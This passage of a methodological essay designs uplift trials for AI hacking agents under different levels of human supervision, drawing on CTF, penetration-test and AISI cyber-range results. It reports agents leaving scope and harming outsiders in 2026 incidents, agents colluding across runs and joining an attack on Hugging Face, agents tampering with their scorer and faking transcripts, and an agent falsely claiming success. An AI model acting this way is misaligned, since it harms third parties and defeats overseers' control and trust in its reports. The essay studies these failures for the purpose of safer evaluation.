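| Cyber-Gateway | 100% of 7 | 0.8 hours | 1 hour |
| Nokia | 100% of 10 | 2.3 hours | 1 hour |
| KDF_Dream | 25% of 4 | 3.3 hours | Unsolved after 10 hours |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 50% of 4 | 7.7 hours | 4 hours |

The student solved four of the five challenges, including one that the competition rated hard. On CorpoFeed, the framework couldn't use a debugging tool properly, so she had to do a calculation by hand. This fully counts as a takeover, and it contributed to her long time on that challenge, though the agent might not have finished without it.

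She usually tried more approaches than the respondents but spent less time on each, as one might expect when an agent makes it easy to try again. That didn't help with KDF_Dream, where about 20 attempts failed. She also reported relying on the AI more when she kept running into obstacles, which is when an agent is most likely to need outside help. A novice's supervision may therefore be weakest at the points where it could matter most.

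She was new to hacking but had about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems. Someone without that background might not have managed the manual calculation. The respondents are not a control group, because they reported their own times from memory and many had used AI in their work. The models were mostly Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, which are far weaker than current ones. The student was also an author of the study. Given these limitations, the study is useful for finding out what can happen during a takeover, but not for estimating uplift.

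### When steering helps and when it harms

Steering is most useful when the person knows something that the agent doesn't, such as which of many targets matters. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten lab challenges modelled on real vulnerabilities. Agents using three 2025 models were generally very good at directed tasks and worse when the researchers gave them less direction. According to CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets*, performance fell sharply when agents had to choose targets and priorities themselves. Newer models have since broken through AISI's hardened network without human direction, so they may need this help less. A two-machine range leaves little to prioritise, so a trial on one would probably understate the value of steering in a large network.

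Interrupting can do harm because it sometimes stops an agent that was about to succeed. Suppose interrupting a stuck agent saves S minutes, interrupting one that is making progress loses C minutes, and when a participant interrupts, the agent is stuck with probability p. Interrupting then saves time on average if pS > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(S + C).

Suppose a mistaken interruption adds 20 minutes to a task. If a weak agent would otherwise have wasted an hour, the participant needs to be right more than 25% of the time to save time on average. That threshold rises to 67% for a better agent that would have found its own way out in ten minutes. A participant who is right half the time would therefore speed up the weak agent and slow down the better one. As models improve, supervisors need better judgement to be useful, unless the better models also get stuck in ways that are easier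 to see.

Careful supervision can also slow participants more than it helps them. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science assessment. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the output, and they completed less. In a CTF, the flag immediately shows whether a solution is valid, so this scrutiny is less useful and the time it takes counts against the participant.

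Hacking competitions suggest that agents add less for the strongest people. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a 2025 event in which teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times faster than the best human ones, but the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best team with AI solved 32. This wasn't a randomized trial, and one team's perfect score could reflect unusual talent, so the result doesn't show that the AI held anyone back.

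Within a trial, comparing runs with and without interventions is also misleading, because people step in when a run is going badly. Suppose 50 of 100 runs go smoothly and 90% of those succeed, while the other 50 get stuck. Stuck runs succeed 20% of the time without help and 40% of the time with it. If participants help in every stuck run and no others, the success rate is 40% with an intervention and 90% without one. Intervening raised the number of successful runs from 55 to 65, but this comparison makes it look harmful.

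Researchers could avoid this by saving a copy of the range and the agent's state at each intervention. They would then run several copies without human input while the participant continued with the original. If the agent in the copies usually escaped the dead end, the participant's help was unnecessary, and if it usually found the file sooner than the participant did, the help was harmful.

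## Unsupervised autonomous runs

In an unsupervised run, no one may give the AI task-related input between launch and end. People can still contribute before and after the run, so researchers have to decide what participants may do at those times.

"Task-related" input is anything that could affect how the attack goes, including a one-word message like "continue". Automatic replies are acceptable if researchers wrote them before the run, because they don't depend on anyone looking at it. Coding agents often need such replies because they tend to check back with the user long before the task is done.

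### Launching and stopping

Either the researchers or the participants can write the launch instruction. Whoever writes it should start from the same task description that people in the other arms receive.

Researchers should choose the tools, because the choice can greatly affect the results. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested one model, GPT-5, in several harnesses on a university network where ten professionals also looked for vulnerabilities. In the paper's own harness, ARTEMIS, the model outscored five of the professionals. It outscored two in OpenAI's Codex and scored below all ten in an academic harness called CyAgent. If participants could pick their own harness, that choice might affect their results more than anything in the instruction.

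Participants shouldn't decide when a run ends, because someone who stops a run that seems to be failing has supervised it. A fixed limit on time or money avoids this. Agents can also end their own runs, often too early. In the university study, Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS to keep going. Whenever the agent tried to finish, the harness summarised its progress, cleared its working memory and started another session. Such a run is still unsupervised, because no human decided whether the agent should continue.

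### Keeping the best of several runs

A participant whose run fails may want to launch the agent again. If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in three runs is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. With ten runs it is 97%. Two trials of the same agent on the same task could therefore report success rates of 30% and 66% just because one allowed a single run and the other allowed three.

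Reruns help less if the same participants keep failing. The table shows three hypothetical groups with the same average success rate per run. Each participant launches their own instruction three times.

| How success varies between participants | One run | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's instruction works 30% of the time | 30% | 66% |
| Half the instructions work 50% of the time, half 10% | 30% | 57% |
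| 30% of the instructions always work, the rest never | 30% | 30% |

A participant who keeps the best result must be able to recognise it. In a CTF, the flag shows whether a run succeeded, but choosing the best of three reports on a company's weaknesses takes some knowledge of security.

A participant who reads the log of a failed run and relaunches with a better instruction is directing the agent, only more slowly than under goal-level direction. In the two-machine range, for example, the second instruction might mention an inner server that the participant discovered in the first run. The strict version of the condition therefore allows one launch per participant. Researchers who want to include reruns can have the harness repeat the same instruction a fixed number of times, without showing the participant anything between runs. They should then report the success rate per run as well as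 per participant, and fit all the runs within the arm's time and budget limits.

### Is any human being helped?

There is a good argument that an unsupervised run doesn't belong in an uplift trial. If researchers choose the target, write the instruction and let the agent work alone, the participant does nothing and has no effect on the results. Subtracting the control arm's success rate from the agent's then compares the agent with people, which is a capability evaluation with a human baseline.

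Researchers can launch unsupervised runs themselves, outside the trial and without participants, for the price of the model use. These runs are still useful because some decisions depend on whether a model can hack without human help. OpenAI sets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity at models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Researchers can test for either ability without a human trial.

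The argument fails if participants choose the target, write the instruction and judge the output, because people can do each of these well or badly. For example, if a trial let participants choose which of five simulated companies to attack, a poor choice could waste the whole run.

The instruction can matter as much. Lin and colleagues asked ARTEMIS to look again for four vulnerabilities that it had missed and professionals had found, giving it hints at five levels of detail. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, but succeeded only once in eight attempts at the two sparsest levels. The pattern is rough, because the agent had only one try at each combination of vulnerability and hint level, and the paper describes one of the results differently in its text and its table. But the agent evidently had the skill to exploit flaws it didn't find unaided, and a participant who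 knew where to look could have told it at launch.

Judging the output requires skill because agents make false claims. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system with a default password, but the system had sent it back to the login page, which someone looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

An uplift trial measures how much access to AI improves people's results, so it doesn't matter if the agent did the work and the person only gave orders. If novices obtain the file in 20% of attempts without AI and in 60% with an agent they launched themselves, access to the agent has raised their success rate by 40 percentage points. Chatbot users also owe part of their results to the AI.

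The case for leaving participants out of the unsupervised arm is stronger for future models. As agents depend less on the launch instruction, everyone's instruction will work about equally well, and the arm will produce the same result with or without participants. Researchers would then need people mainly for the control arm, but they can only find out whether agents have reached that stage by letting participants write some of the instructions.

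### Variation between runs and between people

Agents behave differently from run to run because language models generate text partly at random. This is the only source of variation when researchers launch the same instruction 100 times, but results also vary between people when participants write the instructions.

Suppose again that half of all participants write instructions that work 50% of the time and half write ones that work 10% of the time. The average is 30%. A trial could collect 100 runs in three ways:

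- If 100 participants launch once each, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points.
- If 20 participants' instructions run five times each, it is √((0.04 + 0.17/5)/20), or 6.1 points. Here 0.04 is the variance in the chance of success between people, and 0.17 is the average variance between one person's runs.
- If researchers launch one instruction of their own 100 times and it works 30% of the time, the standard error is 4.6 points again, but it describes only the uncertainty about that instruction.

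With 20 participants, even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of √(0.04/20), or 4.5 percentage points. Treating 100 runs from 20 people as 100 independent results would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

Relying on a single instruction written by researchers can be more seriously misleading. Researchers probably write instructions as well as the better half of participants, so they might report a success rate of about 50%, and rerunning their instruction would never reveal that half the population gets 10%. A trial can measure variation both between instructions and between runs of the same instruction with fairly little extra work if every participant launches once and researchers later rerun each instruction on a clean copy of the range. Only the participant's own launch would count towards the main result.

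### Ten professionals and a university network

The university study that Lin and colleagues published in December 2025 is the closest comparison between agents working alone and skilled people. The target was a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Ten professionals received $2,000 each, had access for four days and worked for up to ten hours. The agents got the same kind of virtual machine and, in most cases, the same researcher-written instruction to find, exploit and log all the vulnerabilities they could. ARTEMIS, one of the agents, ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten.

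Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity. The table gives selected results.

| Participant or agent | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
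| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and one got stuck while surveying the network.

The best agent beat nine of the ten professionals, but it benefited from scoring that did not deduct points for false reports, which someone would have to check in a real engagement. That agent cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The cheaper version, at $18 an hour, came seventh overall.

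The agents' strengths and weaknesses differed from those of the professionals. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS missed this opportunity because it handled graphical interfaces badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals breached. The server's web page wouldn't load in a modern browser, but ARTEMIS worked from the command line. ARTEMIS also investigated several leads at once, while one professional noted a promising server and never returned to it.

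Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for proper statistical tests. Each version of ARTEMIS had only one scored run, so nobody knows how much the best version's second-place ranking would change if the run were repeated. They also mention designing a second version of their agent after analysing how a strong professional had approached the same network. If the scored runs used that version, the comparison favoured the agent somewhat. None of the professionals directed an agent as part of the study, so it can't show whether a professional working with ARTEMIS would have done better than either did alone. Later models have probably improved on the agents' results.

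### AISI's time horizons and cyber ranges

AISI has tracked unsupervised performance on two kinds of task. For short, self-contained tasks, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a time horizon, the task length, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

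In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which is slightly less than threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Two models released afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

AISI could no longer measure the best models properly. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, so the exact time horizon is uncertain. Still, researchers running uplift trials that give people eight hours would probably struggle to find a self-contained challenge that an expert can finish and these models can't.

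Cyber ranges were harder for a while. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises AISI's results on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

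Three successes in ten runs happens to match the 30% rate used above to illustrate reruns, but ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in three further attempts could be anywhere from 19% to 96%.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the hardened network that the two Astra models broke through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, as the model that never solved it. The UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a solution until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

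GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Press coverage emphasised the fastest, which cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time of 15.4 hours. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An eight-hour limit would have turned at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes into failures. With no limit, every run succeeded, so human supervision could save time or money on this range but could not raise the completion rate.

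Some reports compare the five hours with the five months of construction. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one.

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The configuration error mattered more, because it effectively gave the models a foothold inside the network from the start. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately. Even so, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right for what the models can do on a network without human defenders.

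### What a safety monitor may do

A run with a safety monitor is still unsupervised if the monitor can only end the run. If the monitor blocks one action and lets the agent continue, the agent learns that this approach is unavailable and may switch to a better one. An automatic firewall rule can have the same effect, but it applies equally to every run, so it is part of the environment. If the participant may launch another run, the monitor should also withhold the reason for stopping the last one until the session is over, because the reason could contain a hint.

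The university study shows how this can work on a real network. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. The team's monitors were computer science students with security experience, trained by the IT department. They worked from written definitions of out-of-scope activity (anything involving a system not on the approved list) and unsafe activity (such as locking people out of their accounts). They could stop the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection, so they had alternatives if one method failed. Lin and colleagues observed no out-of-scope or unsafe activity.

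The IT staff approved suspicious actions that the network's defences would normally have blocked, which made the target easier than usual for both people and agents. The runs still count as unsupervised because nobody gave the agents advice.

Every agent arm in a trial needs the same kind of monitor with the same written rules. Otherwise a nervous monitor could lower one arm's success rate, or a lenient one could let a run continue because the agent was close to the flag.

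### Scoring a stopped run

How to score an interrupted run depends on why it stopped. Thesis9 reports that an infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy. AISI reports success in all 11 completed runs. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would give a success rate of 92%. Excluding it is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the agent, but rerunning it from a clean start would be better.

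Accidental interruptions can bias results. If a fault has a 2% chance of stopping a run in any given hour, it will interrupt about 10% of five-hour runs and 55% of 40-hour runs. The uninterrupted runs will be faster than average, and if slow runs are less likely to succeed at the task, the uninterrupted runs will also have a higher success rate than average. Replacing the lost runs doesn't fully remove this bias, because slow replacements are as likely to be interrupted as slow originals. It is safer to save the state regularly so that interrupted runs can resume.

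If the monitor stops a run because the agent left its permitted scope, the run should count as a failure in the main result, since the agent didn't complete the permitted task. Leaving such runs out would favour agents that go out of scope whenever they are stuck. Suppose 30 of 100 runs succeed, 60 fail and the monitor stops 10. The success rate is 30% if the stopped runs count as failures and 33% if researchers leave them out. It would be 40% if all ten had continued and succeeded. Reporting both the 30% and the upper limit of 40% is the most informative, because real attackers have no monitor to stop their agents.

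If the monitor stopped a run by mistake, researchers should launch the same instruction again. Someone who doesn't know how well the run was going should decide whether it was a mistake.

### Isolation after the incidents of 2026

An unsupervised condition needs live monitoring more than the other agent conditions do, because no participant is there to notice a problem. In the July incident at AISI, agents under test acted against real people or organisations from the 25th to the 28th. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now introducing it. General security monitoring eventually flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

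The launch instruction also contributed. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without leaving the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or deceive people. Participants who write their own instructions could easily make similar mistakes, such as telling the agent to do whatever it takes. Researchers should therefore add the same fixed rules to every instruction and check that the range has a permitted solution. The network must also block access to out-of-scope systems, because some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

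Runs also need to be isolated from each other. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and it left accounts and files that later agents found and used. A similar incident at OpenAI in July was much larger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

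Besides harming outsiders, this invalidates the statistics. The 66% for three runs assumes that the runs are independent. If the second agent can read what the first one learned, its chance of success may be far higher than 30%, and 100 runs may amount to one long joint effort. Each run therefore needs its own copy of the range, new accounts and separate storage, including in easily overlooked places such as a common server for software packages.

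The agents at OpenAI also tried to fool or tamper with the program that scored them, and they found ways to fake parts of their own transcripts. In a hacking trial, the scoring program and logs should be on machines the agent can't reach, and a recorded flag should count only if the network traffic shows how the agent got it.

By November AISI was running the Zero Energy range without internet access, and the two models that solved it built or repaired their own tools. Capable agents evidently don't need an open connection to succeed. An offline collection of tools and documentation would give weaker agents most of the benefit of a connection, and would make the comparison fairer to agents when people in the control arm can search the web.

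## Specifying each condition so that another team can reproduce it

Nobody can repeat a trial from the phrase "human in the loop", which could mean that the human approves every command, approves one plan, watches the agent and stops it if necessary, or checks its findings the next day. "Default settings" is also an unreliable description, even though anyone can install the product, because companies change their defaults. Such a change can alter the trial's conditions without the researchers doing anything.

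### How "default settings" came to mean two conditions

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve most actions. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team, to "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions. Users who had already chosen a default kept it, though some got a one-time offer to switch.

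A team that ran an arm "with default settings" in July tested something close to per-action approval. By September the default had changed to auto mode, so another team following the same description would have had participants approve almost nothing. A trial that was running when the default changed would have mixed the two conditions. For example, if 100 participants started at an even rate over 60 days centred on the change, and 30% finished with approval and 50% with auto mode, the trial would report a 40% completion rate for its "approval arm", 10 percentage points above the true rate with approval.

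Adding the date isn't enough, because the default also depends on the software version, the plan and how the session starts. The table is based on Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*.

| Session | What happens if nobody chooses a setting |
|---|---|
| Interactive, before version 2.1.228 (macOS and Linux) | Asks the user |
| Interactive, from 2.1.228 until 2.1.283, on a Pro, Max, Ultra or Team plan | Automated check |
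| Interactive, same versions, on other plans | Asks the user |
| Interactive, from 2.1.283, on any plan | Automated check |
| Interactive, in an organisation with the configuration for US health data | Asks the user |
| Non-interactive, from 2.1.302 | Denies any action that needs approval, unless someone has arranged approval in advance |

If researchers launch an unsupervised run without choosing a mode, as in the last row, the harness blocks most of what the agent tries, and the model looks incapable. Before version 2.1.302, some of these runs could start in auto mode instead, for example if the researchers had turned off usage-data reporting.

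The word "default" is ambiguous even in the settings file. The value `default` still selects the mode that prompts the user, although the product's built-in default is now auto mode. Anthropic added the clearer name "Manual" for this mode in version 2.1.200 but kept the old value.

Choosing auto mode explicitly doesn't guarantee it either. The session starts in Manual if the model doesn't support auto mode or Anthropic has temporarily turned it off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, doesn't support auto mode. If a trial compared it with Claude Opus 5 under identical settings, the older model would run with approval prompts and the newer one without them, and researchers could easily mistake the effect of supervision for the effect of the model.

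Auto mode is also an awkward choice for a hacking trial. According to Anthropic, the default check treats only the agent's working folder and its connected code repositories as trusted, and it blocks actions aimed at unfamiliar infrastructure. In the two-machine range, that could include the inner server. Repeated blocks return the decision to the user, so the participant might end up in the approval condition just as the attack reached its hardest step. Researchers who want goal-level direction should turn off both the prompts and the check, and rely on the network to contain the agent.

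### Fixing the model and the harness

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who raised nine kinds of problem. The paper rates each by how specific it is to language models, and only one gets the highest rating: the AI can change during the trial, sometimes without the researchers knowing. This is more likely in longer studies.

An update during the trial may bias the comparison between arms if only some participants receive it. If all participants receive it at the same time, the comparison can remain fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing product. Trials of supervision levels are especially vulnerable because an update to the agent's harness affects three arms but not the chat-only arm, even if everyone receives it on the same day.

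The interviewees want providers to guarantee that a model version will stay fixed for the length of a study, give every model and configuration an identifier, and give researchers secure access to old versions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also advises researchers to pin the model version, but warns that the provider may later withdraw it, making it impossible to repeat the study exactly. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep the files, but they may not be the models that most people use.

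If the provider won't keep the model version fixed, researchers can at least detect changes. They could send the same 50 test prompts every morning and count the refusals. If the count rose from 5 to 20 overnight, they would know that something had changed and when.

The specification has to cover every model in the system. In auto mode, for example, the check is also a language model with its own version, and its output affects what the agent can do. Researchers should also keep the system prompt and tools constant and turn off automatic updates to the harness.

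### The permission settings as a file

Claude Code stores its permission settings in a text file, which researchers can publish. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes three types of rule. "Allow" rules let an action run without asking the user to confirm it, "ask" rules require confirmation, and "deny" rules block the action. The harness enforces these rules whatever the model does, whereas the model may ignore an instruction in its prompt such as "always ask before acting".

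Manual mode alone falls short of per-action approval in three ways. It runs some read-only commands, such as listing a folder or printing a file, without asking. If a participant clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, the permission lasts indefinitely for that project folder, so the next participant who uses it would inherit the permission. In recent versions, the prompt for a shell command may include an option to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode.

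One "ask" rule for all shell commands should fix all three problems. It makes the reading commands trigger a prompt, it overrides saved permissions because the harness applies "ask" rules before "allow" rules, and its prompts don't include the switch. The agent's other tools, such as file editing and web fetching, need separate "ask" rules. Participants could still change the mode from the keyboard, so researchers should disable auto mode and the mode that skips prompts in the managed settings, which users can't override.

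Conditions in which the agent acts without approval need the mode that skips approval prompts. Even in that mode, Claude Code may ask before deleting the whole file system or the user's home folder. Nobody is there to answer in an unsupervised run, so the specification should include an automatic refusal of these requests.

### Training and access in a biology trial

A specification also has to cover what participants learn beforehand and what else they can use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually thorough arrangements for both. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on biology tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and chatbots. About 5% of the chatbot arm and 7% of the internet-only arm completed the main sequence of tasks, and the difference was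 not significant.

Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to an arm. The exercises included writing prompts, uploading documents and dealing with false answers, and used no examples from the study. If only the chatbot arm had received the training, the researchers could not have separated its effect from that of the chatbots.

Participants used the study's laptops and phones, and only during its four-hour sessions. In the internet arm, the researchers blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Participants in the chatbot arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, but no models from other companies. Both arms could read discussion forums but not post, and neither could use email or messaging, because someone outside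 the study might have helped them. The paper lists each type of resource, whether participants could use it and why, and another team could copy this list almost line by line.

The arms worked in separate rooms, and software recorded participants' use of websites and applications. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet arm reported occasional AI use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since people don't always admit to breaking rules, and the researchers couldn't observe what participants did at home.

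The researchers changed which models were available during the trial, adding GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. This suited a study of access to the best available chatbots, but nobody can now recreate the same sequence. Researchers comparing supervision levels have no similar reason to let the models change.

Four hours of training may also have been too little. Some participants used almost no tokens over the eight weeks, while one used 1.4 million. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more skill than the training provided. In a hacking trial with four AI conditions, everyone should practise all four on an unrelated task before assignment. If participants learned only their own set-up after assignment, the arms would differ in training as well as in supervision.

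### Budgets, help and failures

Practitioners often can't tell from a developer's report how a study worked. One asked Paskov and colleagues, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" The specification should state the time limit, when the clock starts and what pauses it.

For agents, the token limit matters as much as the time limit. AISI reports it with its results. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the phrase "given a 2.5M token limit" from AISI's estimate of how fast cyber capability is growing. Without knowing the limit, a reader couldn't tell whether a later agent was better or just had more tokens to use.

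Staff can change a condition by giving a participant a casual hint. In the biology trial, staff gave safety training but no technical instruction. A hacking trial needs a written script for answering questions about equipment and a log of every conversation between staff and participants, because a remark like "have you tried the other machine?" would help any participant who heard it.

Researchers need to set rules for handling refusals and crashes before the trial starts. Refusals were common in the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an unsupervised agent needs an automatic reply, and the wording of that reply may determine whether the agent continues.

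### A completed specification

The table specifies all four conditions for the two-machine range. The products are real, but the numbers are illustrative. "Same" means identical to the column on the left.

| Item | Chat-only advice | Per-action approval | Goal-level direction | Unsupervised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5, one recorded version throughout | Same | Same | Same |
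| Harness | Text-only chat page without tools | Claude Code 2.1.302, updates off | Same | Same |
| Permission settings | None, because the AI can't act | File A: ask before every tool call; other modes disabled | File B: no prompts and no automated check | Same |
| Internet | Participant's browser only; other AI services blocked | Same | Same | Same, until launch |
| Starting information | Task sheet naming the file and the permitted machines | Same | Same | Same |
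| First instruction to the AI | Free | Objective from the task sheet, fixed safety rules, and up to 200 words from the participant | Same | Same |
| Participant must | Carry out every action on the range | Accept or refuse every request | Stay at the screen | Launch the run |
| Participant may | Ask anything, or ignore the chatbot | Give a reason for a refusal | Send messages, pause, change the goal, take over | Do nothing further |
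| Participant may not | Install software | Edit commands or type on the range | Use another AI | Send input or stop the run |
| Time | Eight hours from opening the task sheet | Same | Same | Same |
| Token limit | 100 million | Same | Same | Same |
| Reruns | New chats allowed, on the same copy of the range | One run | One run, with new goals allowed | One launch |
| If the AI refuses or stops early | Participant may rephrase | Harness sends a fixed reply, up to five times | Same, and participant may write | Fixed reply only, up to five times |
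| If a command hangs | Participant stops it | Harness stops it after ten silent minutes | Same, or participant stops it sooner | Harness only |
| If equipment fails | Staff restore the last saved state and pause the clock | Same | Same | Same |
| Training | Three hours before assignment, covering all four set-ups | Same | Same | Same |
| Help from staff | Equipment only, from a script | Same | Same | Same |
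| Safety monitor | May end a session that leaves the range | Same | Same | Same |

Researchers would publish the table with the two permission files, the system prompts, the task sheet, the fixed replies, the staff script and an image of the range. They would also start each participant on a clean copy of the range.

Some entries could reasonably be different. If the clock starts when participants open the task sheet, slow writers leave the unsupervised agent less time, but starting it at launch would give that arm planning time that isn't counted. Requiring people under goal-level direction to stay at the screen makes the condition less like ordinary use, where they might leave, but without this rule some participants would in effect be in the unsupervised condition. To reproduce the conditions, another team needs to know which choices the researchers made.

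### Checking adherence

Adherence is how closely participants followed the way of working prescribed by their assigned condition. A participant who has an agent but never gives it a goal has received a different treatment from the one in the table.

Hong and colleagues counted participants as adherent if they attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, or completed all five tasks early, and used the assigned resources at least once, even for a single web search. This standard is sensible for a trial of access, because people who have a chatbot may decide not to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a stricter example, in which participants use the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. Neither standard can distinguish levels of supervision, because someone who switches off every approval prompt still uses the agent for 100% of the task.

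Each condition therefore needs its own standard. Software should prevent violations where possible, and researchers should measure compliance with any rules it can't enforce. The thresholds in the table are again illustrative.

| Condition | What software enforces | When a session counts as adherent |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only advice | The range accepts connections only from the participant's machine, where installing software is impossible | The logs show no AI acting on the range and no other AI service |
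| Per-action approval | No tool call runs without an answer | A recorded approval precedes every action on the range |
| Goal-level direction | The agent never waits for permission | The participant is at the screen for at least 80% of the run, and fewer than half of their instructions dictate an exact command |
| Unsupervised run | The harness accepts no input after launch | The logs show one launch and no later input from anyone working on the task |

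In an eight-hour session, the 80% rule allows 96 minutes away from the screen, enough for lunch and some breaks. Takeovers don't count against adherence, however long they last.

A pilot shows whether people can meet these standards. One of the practitioners suggested adding AI agents as pilot participants, since they can find broken tasks and loopholes cheaply. Agents would be good at finding commands that a permission file wrongly lets through, but they can't show how closely a human would read a prompt.

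The approval condition needs a separate test of whether participants read the proposals, because a participant can meet its standard by clicking "yes" 200 times. Faulty proposals planted in the pilot can show both whether participants read and whether they can judge, provided that some of the faults take no expertise to recognise, such as a command addressed to a machine that isn't on the task sheet. The harness runs the original command even if the participant approves the faulty one, so the mistake does no harm.

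Four planted proposals per person are too few to judge an individual reliably, but enough to compare groups of about 30. Someone who reads half of the requests, and refuses the planted ones they read, would miss all four 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Someone who refuses 3% of requests at random without reading any would catch at least one 11% of the time (1 − 0.97⁴).

If hardly anyone reads the approval prompts, researchers can make them clearer or show fewer of them. They shouldn't exclude participants who approve without reading from the main trial, since this is part of how people work under this condition.

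The guidelines recommend monitoring the trial on a live dashboard and setting thresholds in advance for a review or a pause. A hacking trial might pause an arm when more than 10% of its sessions break their condition's standard. After the trial, researchers can offer an amnesty in which participants admit to breaking rules without losing their payment. Practitioners also told Paskov and colleagues that incentives should reward compliance. A large prize for finding the flag makes people try as hard as a real attacker might, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

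### Sessions that drift into another condition

A session can start in one condition and end in another. For example, a participant in the approval arm might find the key that changes the mode, one in the goal-level arm might fall asleep, or one in the chat-only arm might get a coding agent running. Researchers need to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of change.

If a session appears to depart from its assigned condition because of a wrong setting, staff should restore the right one, record the time and let the session continue. If the participant broke a rule, staff should remind them of it in scripted words, record the time and let the session continue. Staff should check that the correction works, because disabling auto mode in Claude Code before version 2.1.251 had no effect on a session already using it. If the participant only used a freedom that the condition allows, such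 as a long takeover, staff should do nothing.

The log should show how much of the work happened in each condition. For example, if a participant in the approval condition switches the prompts off after 60 of 200 actions and nobody notices, the agent performs 70% of its actions without consent. Reporting that percentage is much more informative than reporting only a "violation".

A session stays in its assigned arm for the main analysis, even if it comes to resemble another condition, because moving it would undo the random assignment.

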